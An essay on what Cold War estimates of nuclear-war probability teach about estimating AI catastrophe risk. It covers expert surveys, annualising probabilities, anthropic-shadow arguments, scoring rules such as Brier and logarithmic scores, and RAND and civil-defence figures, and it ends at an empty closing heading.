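# What Cold War estimates of nuclear danger teach about estimating the risk of AI catastrophe

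## Nuclear crises, catastrophe surveys and the arithmetic of risk over time

During the Cold War, officials and outside experts sometimes estimated the probability of nuclear war. No nuclear war happened, so nobody can check their estimates against how often such wars occurred. But governments have since opened many of their files, so historians can check much of what the estimators believed about the other side's weapons, orders and intentions. Researchers now ask how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to kill a large part of humanity or permanently end human control of the world. Neither has happened, and the nuclear case offers decades of experience with estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has not yet occurred.

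The guesses differ enormously, even among people who faced the same danger together. When the United States discovered in October 1962 that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, President Kennedy and a small group of advisers spent days deciding how to respond. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Hellman) collects what members of that group later said about the risk. Douglas Dillon recalled no real danger of a nuclear exchange, McGeorge Bundy put it at 1 in 100, and Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. Estimates of the risk from AI vary just as widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that when 1,321 AI researchers answered one question about human extinction, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Besides disagreeing about the risk, people attach numbers to different events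 over different lengths of time, and a reader has to account for those differences before judging how much people disagree.

### The crises and their archives

Much of the argument about nuclear danger depends on a few episodes. In October 1961 American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in divided Berlin. The Cuban missile crisis followed a year later and ended when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for an American pledge not to invade the island and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the Soviet Union warned that it might act alone to enforce a ceasefire, and the United States raised the alert level of its forces. In November 1979 the computers of NORAD, the North American air defence command, falsely reported a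 Soviet missile attack, and Kimball (2019) describes American bomber and missile forces going on full alert. More false warnings followed in 1980; the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* traces the errors of both years to computer tests and worn-out chips. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Later that month a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and a duty officer who doubted the warning prevented a response, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). In November the Western alliance, NATO, rehearsed the release of its nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, at a time when some Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack.

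Records of the Cold War's nuclear crises became public late and unevenly. Thomas Blanton, writing for the Cold War International History Project (2024), describes the sequence for the Cuban missile crisis. Researchers obtained important American documents in 1986 and 1987, and former Soviet officials compared memories with the Americans in Moscow in 1989. At a 1992 conference in Havana, a Soviet general astonished the Americans present by mentioning that Soviet forces on the island had had tactical nuclear weapons, which are short-range weapons for battlefield use. Kennedy's tape recordings of the crisis meetings came out in late 1996, and a second Havana conference in 2002 publicised the nuclear torpedoes aboard Soviet submarines. The official volume of American documents on Berlin came out in late 1993, according to The American Prospect (1994). Papers on the false alarms of 1979 and 1980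 appeared in 2012. The main American study of the 1983 scare, written in 1990 by the president's intelligence advisory board, became public only in October 2015, after a twelve-year fight by the National Security Archive (2015), a research group at George Washington University. The same group published Soviet material from the Ukrainian KGB archives three years later. The State Department has since removed 1983 records that it had already published, according to the National Security Archive.

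Bundy's estimate of 1 in 100 came twenty-six years after the crisis but four years before the first Havana disclosure. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, points out that neither Bundy nor Kennedy knew how close a Soviet submarine had come to firing a nuclear torpedo. He adds that both men could have imagined such events and allowed for them, so it is unclear which way the news would have changed their estimates.

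### What a survey of AI catastrophe asks

The respondents in these surveys are mostly AI researchers, sometimes alongside forecasters and the public. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), the largest survey of AI researchers, collected answers in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in six leading venues. Random subgroups got one of three wordings of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the typical answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments) and members of the public. In the May and June 2026 round, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel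 was asked whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on 272 experts, uses a much lower threshold, counting more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic.

### Beliefs, medians and means

When an insurer says that a house like yours has a 1% chance of burning down, there is a count of burnt houses behind the figure. There is no such count for superpower wars or AI catastrophes. The number is a degree of belief: how strongly one person, knowing what that person knows, expects the event. One way to pin it down is with a bet. If you give an event 10%, a prize that depends on it should be worth as much to you as the same prize for drawing the single red ball from a bag of ten. (Nobody could collect on extinction,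 so there the bet is only a thought experiment.)

On this view, two people with different information can hold different probabilities without either being mistaken. In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 national security experts for the chance of a nuclear explosion in an attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and the answers ran from 0 to 100%. Scouras argues, by contrast, that most of these experts must have been wrong, because only one band on that scale can contain the true probability. His argument assumes that a single true probability exists independently of what anyone knows, which is contested for an event that can happen only once. He also observes that intuitive estimates of nuclear risk tend to cluster at 1% and 50%, which is harder to dispute. People may have little more than a coarse scale in mind, on which 1% means "unlikely but real" and 50% means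 "could go either way". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who gives a 10–20% chance of AI catastrophe, told CNN that all such figures are gut feeling, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports.

Surveys usually summarize hundreds of these beliefs with either the median, which is the middle answer when all are ranked, or the mean, which is their sum divided by the number of people. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%, the median is 5% and the mean is 19.4%, most of which comes from one person. Answers about catastrophe tend to be lopsided in this way because a minority give very high figures and no one can answer below 0% to offset them. In Kauk's sample, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.2%.

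Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median is the answer of the respondent in the middle, however extreme the others are. The mean makes more sense for someone who suspects that any of the respondents might be right and cannot tell which, because it gives weight to the 80% answer, though a few careless answers can also pull it upwards. The choice can also affect whether opinion appears to have changed. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely extremely bad outcomes would be once machines outperform people at every task, the mean answer fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%.

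Sometimes neither the mean nor the median summarises a survey well. In the Lugar survey, the most common answers were in the 1–9% range, with a second peak at 50–59%. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the median as 20%, which lies between the two peaks.

### From one year to a century

Hellman refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" because it has no meaning without a stated time period. An annual probability is the chance of the event happening within one year. A cumulative probability is the chance of it happening at least once within a longer stated period. Converting one into the other requires only working out the chance that the event does not happen.

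Call the annual probability p. The chance of getting through one year is then 1 − p. If every year carries the same risk, and one year's outcome has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through T years is 1 − p multiplied by itself T times. The cumulative probability P is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

If the risk of an event is 1% a year, the chance of a century without one is 0.99^100, or 36.6%, so the chance of at least one is 63.4%. Adding up 1% for each of the hundred years would give 100%, which is too high because it counts futures with two or more events more than once. For small risks over short periods, adding gives nearly the right answer, as the table shows.

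| Annual probability | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 3% | 26.3% | 78.2% | 95.2% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

Hellman's own estimate of the risk of nuclear war is around 1% a year, by which he means anything from a third of a percent to 3%. Over the 85-year life of a child born today, the low end gives a 25% chance of nuclear war and the high end 92%.

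Annualising runs the formula backwards, turning a cumulative probability into the constant yearly probability that would produce it:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

The Lugar experts' median of 20% over ten years is equivalent to 2.2% a year. Their median of 10% over five years is equivalent to 2.1% a year, so the two answers closely agree. An annual rate is only as accurate as the period used to calculate it. In their text, Williams and colleagues report that a 2015 poll of 50 national security experts gave a median of 5% over 25 years, or 0.2% a year, but their table lists the same poll as 6.8% by 2030, or 0.45% a year.

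Annualising answers before or after taking the median gives the same result, because annualising keeps the answers in the same order. For the mean, the order of the two steps matters. If two people give 1% and 90% over a century, their mean is 45.5%, which annualises to 0.6%, but annualising each answer first gives a mean of 1.1%.

The bigger weakness is the assumption of a constant, independent yearly risk. Hellman adopts it because nobody knows when the next crisis will come, but he acknowledges that past risk was very uneven. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the nuclear risk in the 66 years from 1955, though it made up only 0.13% of that time. Averaging hides this unevenness. If a century had one year with a 30% risk and ninety-nine years with a 0.1% risk, the cumulative risk would be 36.6%. Annualising that would give 0.45%,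 which was not the risk in any of the hundred years.

Independence also fails, less obviously, when the level of risk is itself uncertain. Suppose you think the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 3%. Your probability for next year is the average, 1.55%, which the formula turns into 79% over a century. The correct answer is about 52%, the average of the two century-long risks in the table, 9.5% and 95.2%. The formula's figure is too high because it doesn't account for the fact that each year without a catastrophe is some evidence that the yearly risk is the lower one.

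Forecasters do not always assume that risk is constant over time. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a forecasting contest on catastrophic risks, twelve nuclear experts gave median probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 that a nuclear catastrophe would cut the world's population by at least a tenth. Williams and colleagues annualise all three to between 0.11% and 0.12%, a nearly constant risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI experts, told to assume rapid AI progress, gave medians of 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which imply a risk of roughly 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards.

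Some figures cannot be converted into a yearly risk. The extinction question that Kauk took from the survey by Grace and colleagues has no end date. If it means "ever", any constant yearly risk, however small, adds up to certainty in the long run. Someone who answers 5% must therefore expect the yearly risk to fall towards zero, perhaps because humanity either loses control of AI early or learns to manage it.

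### Four events under one name

An estimate of probability must also specify the event, and "nuclear war" can mean several. The mildest is the use of a single weapon, such as a terrorist bomb or a detonation in a remote area. The Lugar question covered this and anything worse. A major war kills millions of people. Williams and colleagues set their threshold at 10 million deaths before 2045, which a war between India and Pakistan alone could reach. In a full superpower exchange, the United States and the Soviet Union, or now Russia, fire most of their nuclear weapons. Proud Prophet, an American war game of June 1983 that used real war plans, ended in such an exchange. Hellman quotes a participant's account that half a billion people were killed in the game's first exchanges and that at least as many more would have died from radiation and starvation.

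Scouras accepts that nuclear war could kill billions but sees no credible scenario in which it causes human extinction. He reviews the mechanisms people have feared since 1942. Physicists calculated that a bomb was virtually certain not to ignite the atmosphere, and fallout turned out to be more limited than the novels of the 1950s depicted. People later worried about the ozone layer and then about nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities dims the sun and harvests fail. He writes that few scientists seem to regard even nuclear winter as a threat to the survival of the species.

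Since each of these events includes the ones worse than it, a worse event can't be more probable than a milder one. How steeply the probability falls depends on the chance of escalation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance of some nuclear use in the next decade, that a quarter of such cases would grow into a major war, and that a fifth of major wars would become a full exchange. The three probabilities are then 20%, 5% and 1%. Three experts who agreed on all of these numbers could still seem to disagree if each quoted a different one.

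Writers on nuclear risk often treat events of different severity as one. Hellman acknowledges using "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably for ease of exposition, even though a nuclear war could stay limited. Writers on AI risk do the same. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with the 5% for the death of a tenth of humanity under rapid progress. Grace and colleagues' wording also covers permanent disempowerment, in which everyone might still be alive.

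Even the estimates from the Cuban missile crisis may not all describe the same event. According to his speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy spoke of the odds of war, while Dillon's remark was about a nuclear exchange. An adviser who expected American air strikes on Cuba, but did not expect Moscow to respond with nuclear weapons, could have agreed with both.

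## What it means for an estimate of an event that never happened to be accurate

For most forecasts, accuracy means agreement with what happened. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on about ten of them, the forecasts are well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Calibration is a property of the whole set of forecasts, and one dry day cannot show whether 10% was right for that day. Estimates of nuclear war don't come in such sets. Someone who calls one accurate could mean that it fits the outcome, that it was reasonable at the time, that the beliefs behind it were true, or that it is consistent with the same person's other estimates.

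Statisticians grade a single forecast with a scoring rule, most often the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose that Dillon, Bundy and Kennedy were all talking about the same event in the Cuban missile crisis. Dillon, who saw no real danger, scores 0, Bundy's 1 in 100 scores 0.0001 and Kennedy's one in three scores 0.11. Dillon's score is the best, but someone who knew nothing about the crisis could have matched it by saying zero. A forecast also has to be worded clearly enough to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists vague wording among the obstacles to checking old forecasts, and "the odds of war" is fairly vague.

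An estimate is reasonable if it follows from what the person knew at the time. A surgeon who puts the risk of an operation at 2% and then loses the patient may still have made a reasonable estimate. To judge this, you have to look at how the person reached the number. Rowe and Beard, who reviewed methods for estimating existential risk, recommend ranking the methods and attaching a measure of confidence to the results. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set a stricter standard in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They recognise three possible grounds for a probability: the frequency of similar events, a theory that allows a calculation, and personal judgment. They think that estimates of extinction from AI rest on judgment alone, which they consider guesswork. Kennedy's estimate would also be guesswork by this standard, because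 he had no series of similar crises to count and no theory of Soviet behaviour that produced numbers.

Historians can use archives to check the factual beliefs behind an estimate. Suppose an adviser put the risk of war at 1%, partly because he believed that Soviet troops in Cuba had no battlefield nuclear weapons. That belief was false, and correcting it should probably have raised his estimate, but historians can't look up how much higher it should have been.

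A person's estimates are coherent if they are consistent with each other. If you give 1% for nuclear war next year and also 1% for the next century, you are claiming that the risk disappears after next year, which is probably not what you meant. You can check coherence as soon as someone gives the estimates, without waiting for events, but this check can't show that the estimates are accurate. Someone who put the risk at 50% a year and practically 100% a century would be badly wrong, even though those estimates are coherent.

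### One crisis without a war

The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence against Kennedy's lower figure, a one in three chance of war, because that figure still made peace twice as likely as war. Bundy's 1 in 100 gave peace a 99% chance, about 1.5 times the 67% that Kennedy's gave it. Someone who began evenly divided between the two figures should therefore end up about 60% confident in Bundy's and 40% in Kennedy's. A larger shift would require other evidence, such as evidence about Soviet orders or Khrushchev's intentions.

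A run of crises would be more informative than one. If eight crises each carried an independent one-in-three chance of war, the chance of getting through all eight without war would be 3.9%, and most people would then suspect that one in three was too high. But Kennedy's figure was for one crisis, and hardly anyone would name seven others that were as dangerous.

### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

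The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly with its first test in 1949, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since then. If the annual risk of such use was a constant p, the chance of none by 2026 is (1 − p)^77. The last column of the table shows the probability that someone who initially thought the four rates equally likely would assign to each after taking this record into account.

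| Constant annual risk | Chance of no nuclear war, 1949–2026 | Belief in this rate afterwards, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 3% | 10% | 6% |
| 1% | 46% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 62% |

The record all but rules out a constant risk of 10% a year, which would produce 77 years without nuclear use only about once in 3,300 tries. At 3% a year, the chance of such a record would be about one in ten. By the usual statistical convention, which rejects a hypothesis when it gives the observed result less than a 5% chance, the record rules out constant risks above about 3.8% a year. Hellman's estimate of 1% a year is well below that limit. Because the record contains no nuclear use of any kind, the same limit applies to the risk of anything worse, including a full exchange.

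The table does little to distinguish between annual risks of 1% or less. A record of no war is only twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, and lowering the risk to 0.01% raises the chance of that record only from 93% to 99%. Even at 1%, you would expect only 0.77 of a war in 77 years, so seeing none is no surprise, and a lower risk can't make it much less surprising. It would take about 330 years without a war before the record was twenty times as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, and about 3,300 years to separate 0.01% from 0.1% as clearly. Yet over a century, the chance of war is about 63% at an annual risk of 1% and about 10% at 0.1%.

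The record also tests only the total risk over the period, not how the risk was spread across the years. Suppose that 1962 carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war and each of the other 76 years carried a 0.5% chance. The chance of no war would then be about 46%, the same as for a constant 1% a year. So even the long record is consistent with Kennedy's estimate, provided that crises like Cuba were rare.

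### Histories that leave nobody to study them

Some people object that the record could not have looked any different to anyone alive today. The blog post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* gives the example, before attacking the argument, that humanity might have blown itself up in the 1960s in 99% of possible worlds, and you would still have been born in one of the others. The objection appeals to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only histories with surviving observers can be studied. If the objection is right, even the 10% row of the table proves nothing.

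The academic version comes from Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*. Call P the probability that some catastrophe happens in a given stretch of the past, and Q the probability that humanity survives it if it does. People who are alive afterwards will then find the catastrophe in their past with probability

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening, and only a 10% chance of leaving survivors if it does, then just 9% of the histories that still contain people include the eruption. On this view, anyone who estimates the risk from the record will get a figure 5.5 times too low. As the chance of survival falls towards zero, this error grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can learn nothing from the record about events that would certainly wipe out humanity. They wrote mainly about natural dangers such as asteroids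 and supervolcanoes, and mentioned nuclear war only as an example of an existential risk.

For nuclear war, Q is probably not small. A single bomb or a regional war would leave nearly everyone alive, and Scouras sees no credible way for even a full exchange to cause extinction. A commenter in the online discussion *nuclear war anthropics* argues that if nuclear war had been very likely, there should be many possible histories in which much of the United States and the Soviet Union was destroyed and people elsewhere survived. Survivors would then often find themselves in a ruined world, which we do not.

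We can allow generously for the objection by putting the table's figures into the formula and letting Q be the share of people who would survive a nuclear war. If every nuclear war killed half of humanity, the chance that observers find a clean record would rise from 0.03% to 0.06% at an annual risk of 10%, and from 10% to 17% at an annual risk of 3%. If every nuclear war killed nine people in ten, the two chances would be 0.3% and 51%. So even on that assumption 10% a year remains untenable, though 3% a year becomes easy to believe. The table would provide no evidence about the annual risk only if practically every nuclear war would have killed everyone.

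Even in that extreme case the objection may fail. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) describes an Earthling whose planet has supervolcanoes that can end all life, and a Martian who studies the same planet in safety. The Martian could have found Earth dead, so when she finds it still alive after many generations, she reasonably infers that deadly eruptions are rare. The Earthling knows the same facts about Earth's history. He also knows that he is the Earthling, but this has no bearing on volcanoes, so he should reach the same estimate.

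Thomas also explains where the factor of 5.5 goes wrong. It accounts for survivors tending to see fewer eruptions than threatened them, which is a reason to raise the estimate. But it omits that their long survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare, which is a reason to lower the estimate, and the two adjustments cancel out. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* reaches a similar result for the Cold War using a different rule, which is to reason as if you were randomly drawn from all the people who ever live. It starts with even odds between a high nuclear risk, which humanity had a 1% chance of surviving, and a low one, which it had a 90% chance of surviving. Finding yourself alive after the Cold War cuts the probability of the high risk from 50% to 1.1%.

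Philosophers still disagree about such rules. The answer can change if the universe has so many inhabited planets that somebody survives however high the risk, and if you count only people born after the danger as people you might have been. But Thomas's argument is stronger. A patient who wakes up after an operation could not have observed dying from it, but still has good evidence that the operation does not kill 99% of patients. The objection therefore gives little reason to doubt the table for nuclear wars in general, and at most weakens it for the few that might have killed everybody.

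### What 47 forecasters expected in 1988 and 1997

The table tests constant rates that nobody in particular proposed. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) is the best source of estimates that people wrote down in advance and that are now old enough to score. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including four specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread, and only 34 took part in 1997, including 11 proliferation experts.

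In both years the researchers named 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and asked how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 they added 40 questions about borders and secession, and one about nuclear war. Forecasters spent only about an hour on the proliferation questions. They chose probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, so anyone who thought a probability was below 5% had to answer zero. Zeros made up 65% of all the answers, and any of them could have meant 4% or one in a billion.

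The experts forecast nuclear proliferation well. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became nuclear powers by 2022. In their 25-year forecasts, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Across all three forecast periods, the experts' average Brier score was 0.03, better than the others' 0.06 and the 0.08 a forecaster would have scored by always predicting no change. There were enough questions to measure calibration, which was good in both groups. The experts' advantage came almost entirely from distinguishing likely proliferators from unlikely ones. They had no advantage on questions about borders and secession.

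Even these scores depend partly on how history turned out. Experts had given Iran a 52% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power within 25 years, and *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock and his co-authors, points out that nobody knows how close Iran came. It adds that counting Iran as a nuclear power would slightly increase the experts' lead, but that the lead would quickly vanish if an Iranian bomb had led one country after another, in the Arab world and beyond, to build its own.

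The question about nuclear war, asked only in 1997, was whether anyone would use one or more nuclear weapons in combat against military or civilian targets. A warning shot did not count. The groups gave these average answers:

| Period from 1997 | 11 proliferation experts | 23 other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

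The experts' averages are roughly coherent, since all four imply an annual risk between 0.5% and 0.7%. The groups differ by more than chance would easily produce among so few people only on the 10-year question. No nuclear war happened, so the experts had the better Brier score on the 10- and 25-year questions combined, 0.01 against the other group's 0.06.

This is far weaker evidence for expertise than the proliferation result. Twenty-five years without nuclear use had an 89% chance if the experts' 11% was right, and an 82% chance if the others' 18% was right. The outcome favours the experts' figure by a ratio of less than 1.1, which is even weaker evidence than the end of the Cuban crisis gave for Bundy's figure over Kennedy's. Part of the gap in scores also reflects a few high answers among the non-experts rather than their typical view. Someone who said 13% for the first ten years would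 have scored 0.017 on that question, whereas the non-experts averaged 0.04.

Tetlock and colleagues hoped to use forecasters' track records to choose between rival forecasts for 2047 and 2097, but the two groups gave nearly identical answers for those dates. The experts' success on proliferation also may not make their views on war more credible, because across all 34 forecasters, how much proliferation people expected had almost no connection with how likely they thought nuclear war was.

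### Why low estimates look good until the disaster

When an event does not happen, the Brier score is the square of the forecast probability, so the lowest forecast gets the best score, whatever the true risk was. Suppose the true chance of nuclear war over ten years was 13%, and one forecaster said 13% while another said 5%. The second forecast was too low by a factor of more than two, but it would still get the better score 87% of the time.

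The same effect appears in how the 1997 forecasters' scores varied with their views of the past. Those who believed that the superpowers had often come close to nuclear war, or that deterrence was fragile, tended to give higher probabilities of war and so got worse scores. This shows only that they were worried and that the following 25 years were peaceful, not that the Cold War had been safer than they believed.

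Tetlock and colleagues tested how much the ranking depended on peace by rescoring the forecasts as if a nuclear war had happened. If the war had come between 1997 and 2007, the experts' average Brier score would be 0.85 and the others' 0.73, so the experts would do worse. If it had come between 2007 and 2022, the scores would be 0.40 and 0.37. The same reversal would happen to any group that took a danger less seriously than everyone else did, because of how the scores are calculated. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody will ever know whether the risk in those years was 5% a year and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of going 25 years without a nuclear war.

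For catastrophes, they recommend replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives an event probability f, the score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it does not. As with the Brier score, lower is better. The two scores treat ordinary mistakes similarly but diverge when a forecaster gives a tiny probability to an event that then happens.

| Forecast of war | Brier, no war | Brier, war | Logarithmic, no war | Logarithmic, war |
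|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.903 | 0.051 | 3.00 |
| 13% | 0.017 | 0.757 | 0.139 | 2.04 |
| One in three | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.405 | 1.10 |

If war comes, forecasters who said 0.1% and 5% receive similar Brier scores, both close to the maximum penalty of 1. Under the logarithmic score, the first forecaster's penalty is more than twice the second's, and anyone who said zero receives an infinite penalty that no later success can offset. Tetlock and colleagues consider the Brier score suitable for routine events, whose sizes cluster around an average, and the logarithmic score suitable for events such as wars, a few of which are vastly worse than the rest. Society has far more to lose from a forecaster who dismisses a real catastrophe than from one who worries too much, and they want forecasters to be more averse to the first error too.

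The researchers' data could not show the full effect, because forecasters gave probabilities on an eleven-point scale. Someone who privately thought nuclear war a one-in-a-million event and someone who thought it a 4% risk would both have chosen zero. To avoid infinite penalties, the researchers changed every zero to 1% before applying the logarithmic score, so both forecasters would have got the same score. They now regret the scale and suggest one that lets people give probabilities as close to zero as they like.

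As the table shows, the lowest forecast ranks first under both rules for as long as there is no war. The logarithmic score changes the penalty a forecaster risks, which may make people choose a number more carefully, but it can't reveal how dangerous a peaceful period was.

It may also encourage the opposite mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, and so exaggerates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they calculate that you would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better record under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. The numbers are so large because only one forecast in a hundred falls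 below the 1% floor, and each exaggeration barely worsens the score.

From this they infer that a forecaster who is unsure should report the high end of the plausible range. That goes too far, because both scoring rules reward a forecaster for reporting the average of the range, as a footnote in the same essay explains. The average can still be high, though. If you think 0.01%, 1% and 10% are equally plausible, it is 3.7%. Their calculation also shows a limit to what forecasters can prove by doing well on questions that resolve soon, such as the short-run ones that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked alongside their long-run ones in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Such a record can expose people who dismiss dangers that turn out to be real, but it will almost never expose people who say 1% when they should have said one in a million.

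## What officials and experts said the odds were during the Cold War

Most of Tetlock's forecasters gave their answers in 1997, when the Cold War was over. Officials and experts also left contemporaneous estimates, meaning probabilities stated during a danger, before anyone knows how it will end. Some made these estimates to price insurance or plan shelters, and others to frighten governments into an agreement. The purpose affects what a figure means. For instance, a planner who prepares for an attack in a particular year may not expect one then.

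### The RAND panel of 1963 and 1964

In 1963 the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute that worked mostly for the American military, began an experiment in forecasting the next fifty years. Gordon and Helmer (1964) wrote in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* that they had found almost no tested methods for forecasting so far ahead. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, weapons and the prevention of war, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart.

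Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions separately by letter instead of meeting as a committee. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, with some of the reasons behind unusual ones, and the experts may then revise their answers. Gordon and Helmer hoped this would stop people from following the most eminent person in the room, or from defending an opinion only because they had voiced it in public.

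Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, half of whom worked for RAND or advised it. The 82 included 20 engineers, 17 physical scientists, nine social scientists, one military officer, and the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. The membership of the war panel kept changing. Its members returned 18 questionnaires in June 1963 and 17 in January 1964. The percentages in the study's appendix imply that the panel had 32 members in all, of whom 17 answered one questionnaire and only six answered all four. Gordon and Helmer also accepted answers from people who volunteered for panels other than their own, and acknowledged that this diluted the expertise a little.

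The panel estimated the probability of "another major war" within 10 years and within 25, in both June and January. The median for 10 years was 10% both times. The median for 25 years was 20% in January, but the study's opening summary gives 25%, which may be the June figure. The January medians are equivalent to 1.0% and 0.9% a year.

The question did not contain the word "nuclear". Gordon and Helmer evidently had a world war in mind, because they turned the January answers into an 80–85% chance of reaching 1984 without a "third world war". But a panel member could also have counted a large conventional war in Europe. If so, their probability of nuclear war was lower than the answer they gave, by an unknown amount.

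The panel also judged how a major war would start if one occurred. The right-hand column below multiplies each share by the 10-year median of 10% to give a rough probability of a war starting that way.

| Route to a major war | Share of the risk | Implied chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| A political crisis that escalates | 45% | 4.5% |
| A minor war that grows more violent | 37% | 3.7% |
| Inadvertence | 11% | 1.1% |
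| A surprise attack with no acute crisis under way | 7% | 0.7% |

Gordon and Helmer thought the panel's main job was to find ways to prevent such a war. Its members proposed 42 measures. The ones they rated most desirable included larger Western conventional forces, better protection for command systems and retaliatory weapons, and weapons for both sides that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate later but would be useless for a surprise strike. Each member then estimated how much the risk would fall if governments vigorously pursued the measures that member favoured. On that assumption, the group's median estimate fell from 10% to 2.5% for the 10-year period and from 20% to 6% for the 25-year period.

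The median member expected good policy to cut the risk by only 25% over 10 years and 33% over 25. This is consistent with the larger fall in the median estimate of risk. Suppose three people put the risk at 2%, 10% and 12%, and think good policy would change it to 2%, 2.5% and 9%. The median estimate falls from 10% to 2.5%, a cut of 75%. But the three people expect cuts of zero, 75% and 25%, so the median cut is 25%. The 25% and 33% figures are therefore the better guide to what a typical member thought policy could achieve.

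### Figures for insurance and civil defence

Several American bodies estimated the annual probability of nuclear war for practical use. *War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)*, by the anonymous compiler ajj (2022), collects the public estimates. The highest is about 10% a year, from a 1953 article on war damage insurance by Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND. Insurers need such an estimate to set premiums. If war has a 10% chance of occurring in a given year and would destroy a fifth of the insured property, the insurer has to charge 2% of the property's value each year just to cover expected losses. ajj adds that the 10% rested on assumptions similar to those behind recent estimates for years of heightened risk, so Hirshleifer may not have meant it as a rate for the whole Cold War.

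Later estimates were lower. RAND's consensus in the early 1960s was 1% a year, close to what Gordon and Helmer's panel implied. In 1970 a study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, gave a median of 0.5% a year and a mean of 1%. That year the Office of Civil Defense, which handled shelters and evacuation for the Army Department, gave a median of 1% and a mean of 2%. In both groups the mean was twice the median, which suggests that a minority was much more worried than the rest.

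ajj takes all of these from *The Case for Civil Defense*, a 1972 report that Jack Greene wrote for the Office of Civil Defense. An office whose budget depended on the danger of war had a reason to see that danger as substantial, and its figures were double those of the Joint Chiefs. On the other hand, Greene reported the lower figures too, and a gap between 0.5% and 1% is small for estimates of this kind. The compilation gives neither the wording of the questions nor the number of people who answered them, so it is hard to tell whether the two groups really disagreed.

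The lowest figure comes from a 1983 planning guide by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which took over civil defence at the end of the 1970s. ajj summarises it as 0.1% a year, but a footnote gives it as 1 in 1,000 "or less". The figure is therefore an upper limit, and even someone who thought the risk was one in a million could have accepted it. FEMA issued the guide in the same year that the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner and NATO held the Able Archer 83 exercise.

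### Dates to prepare for

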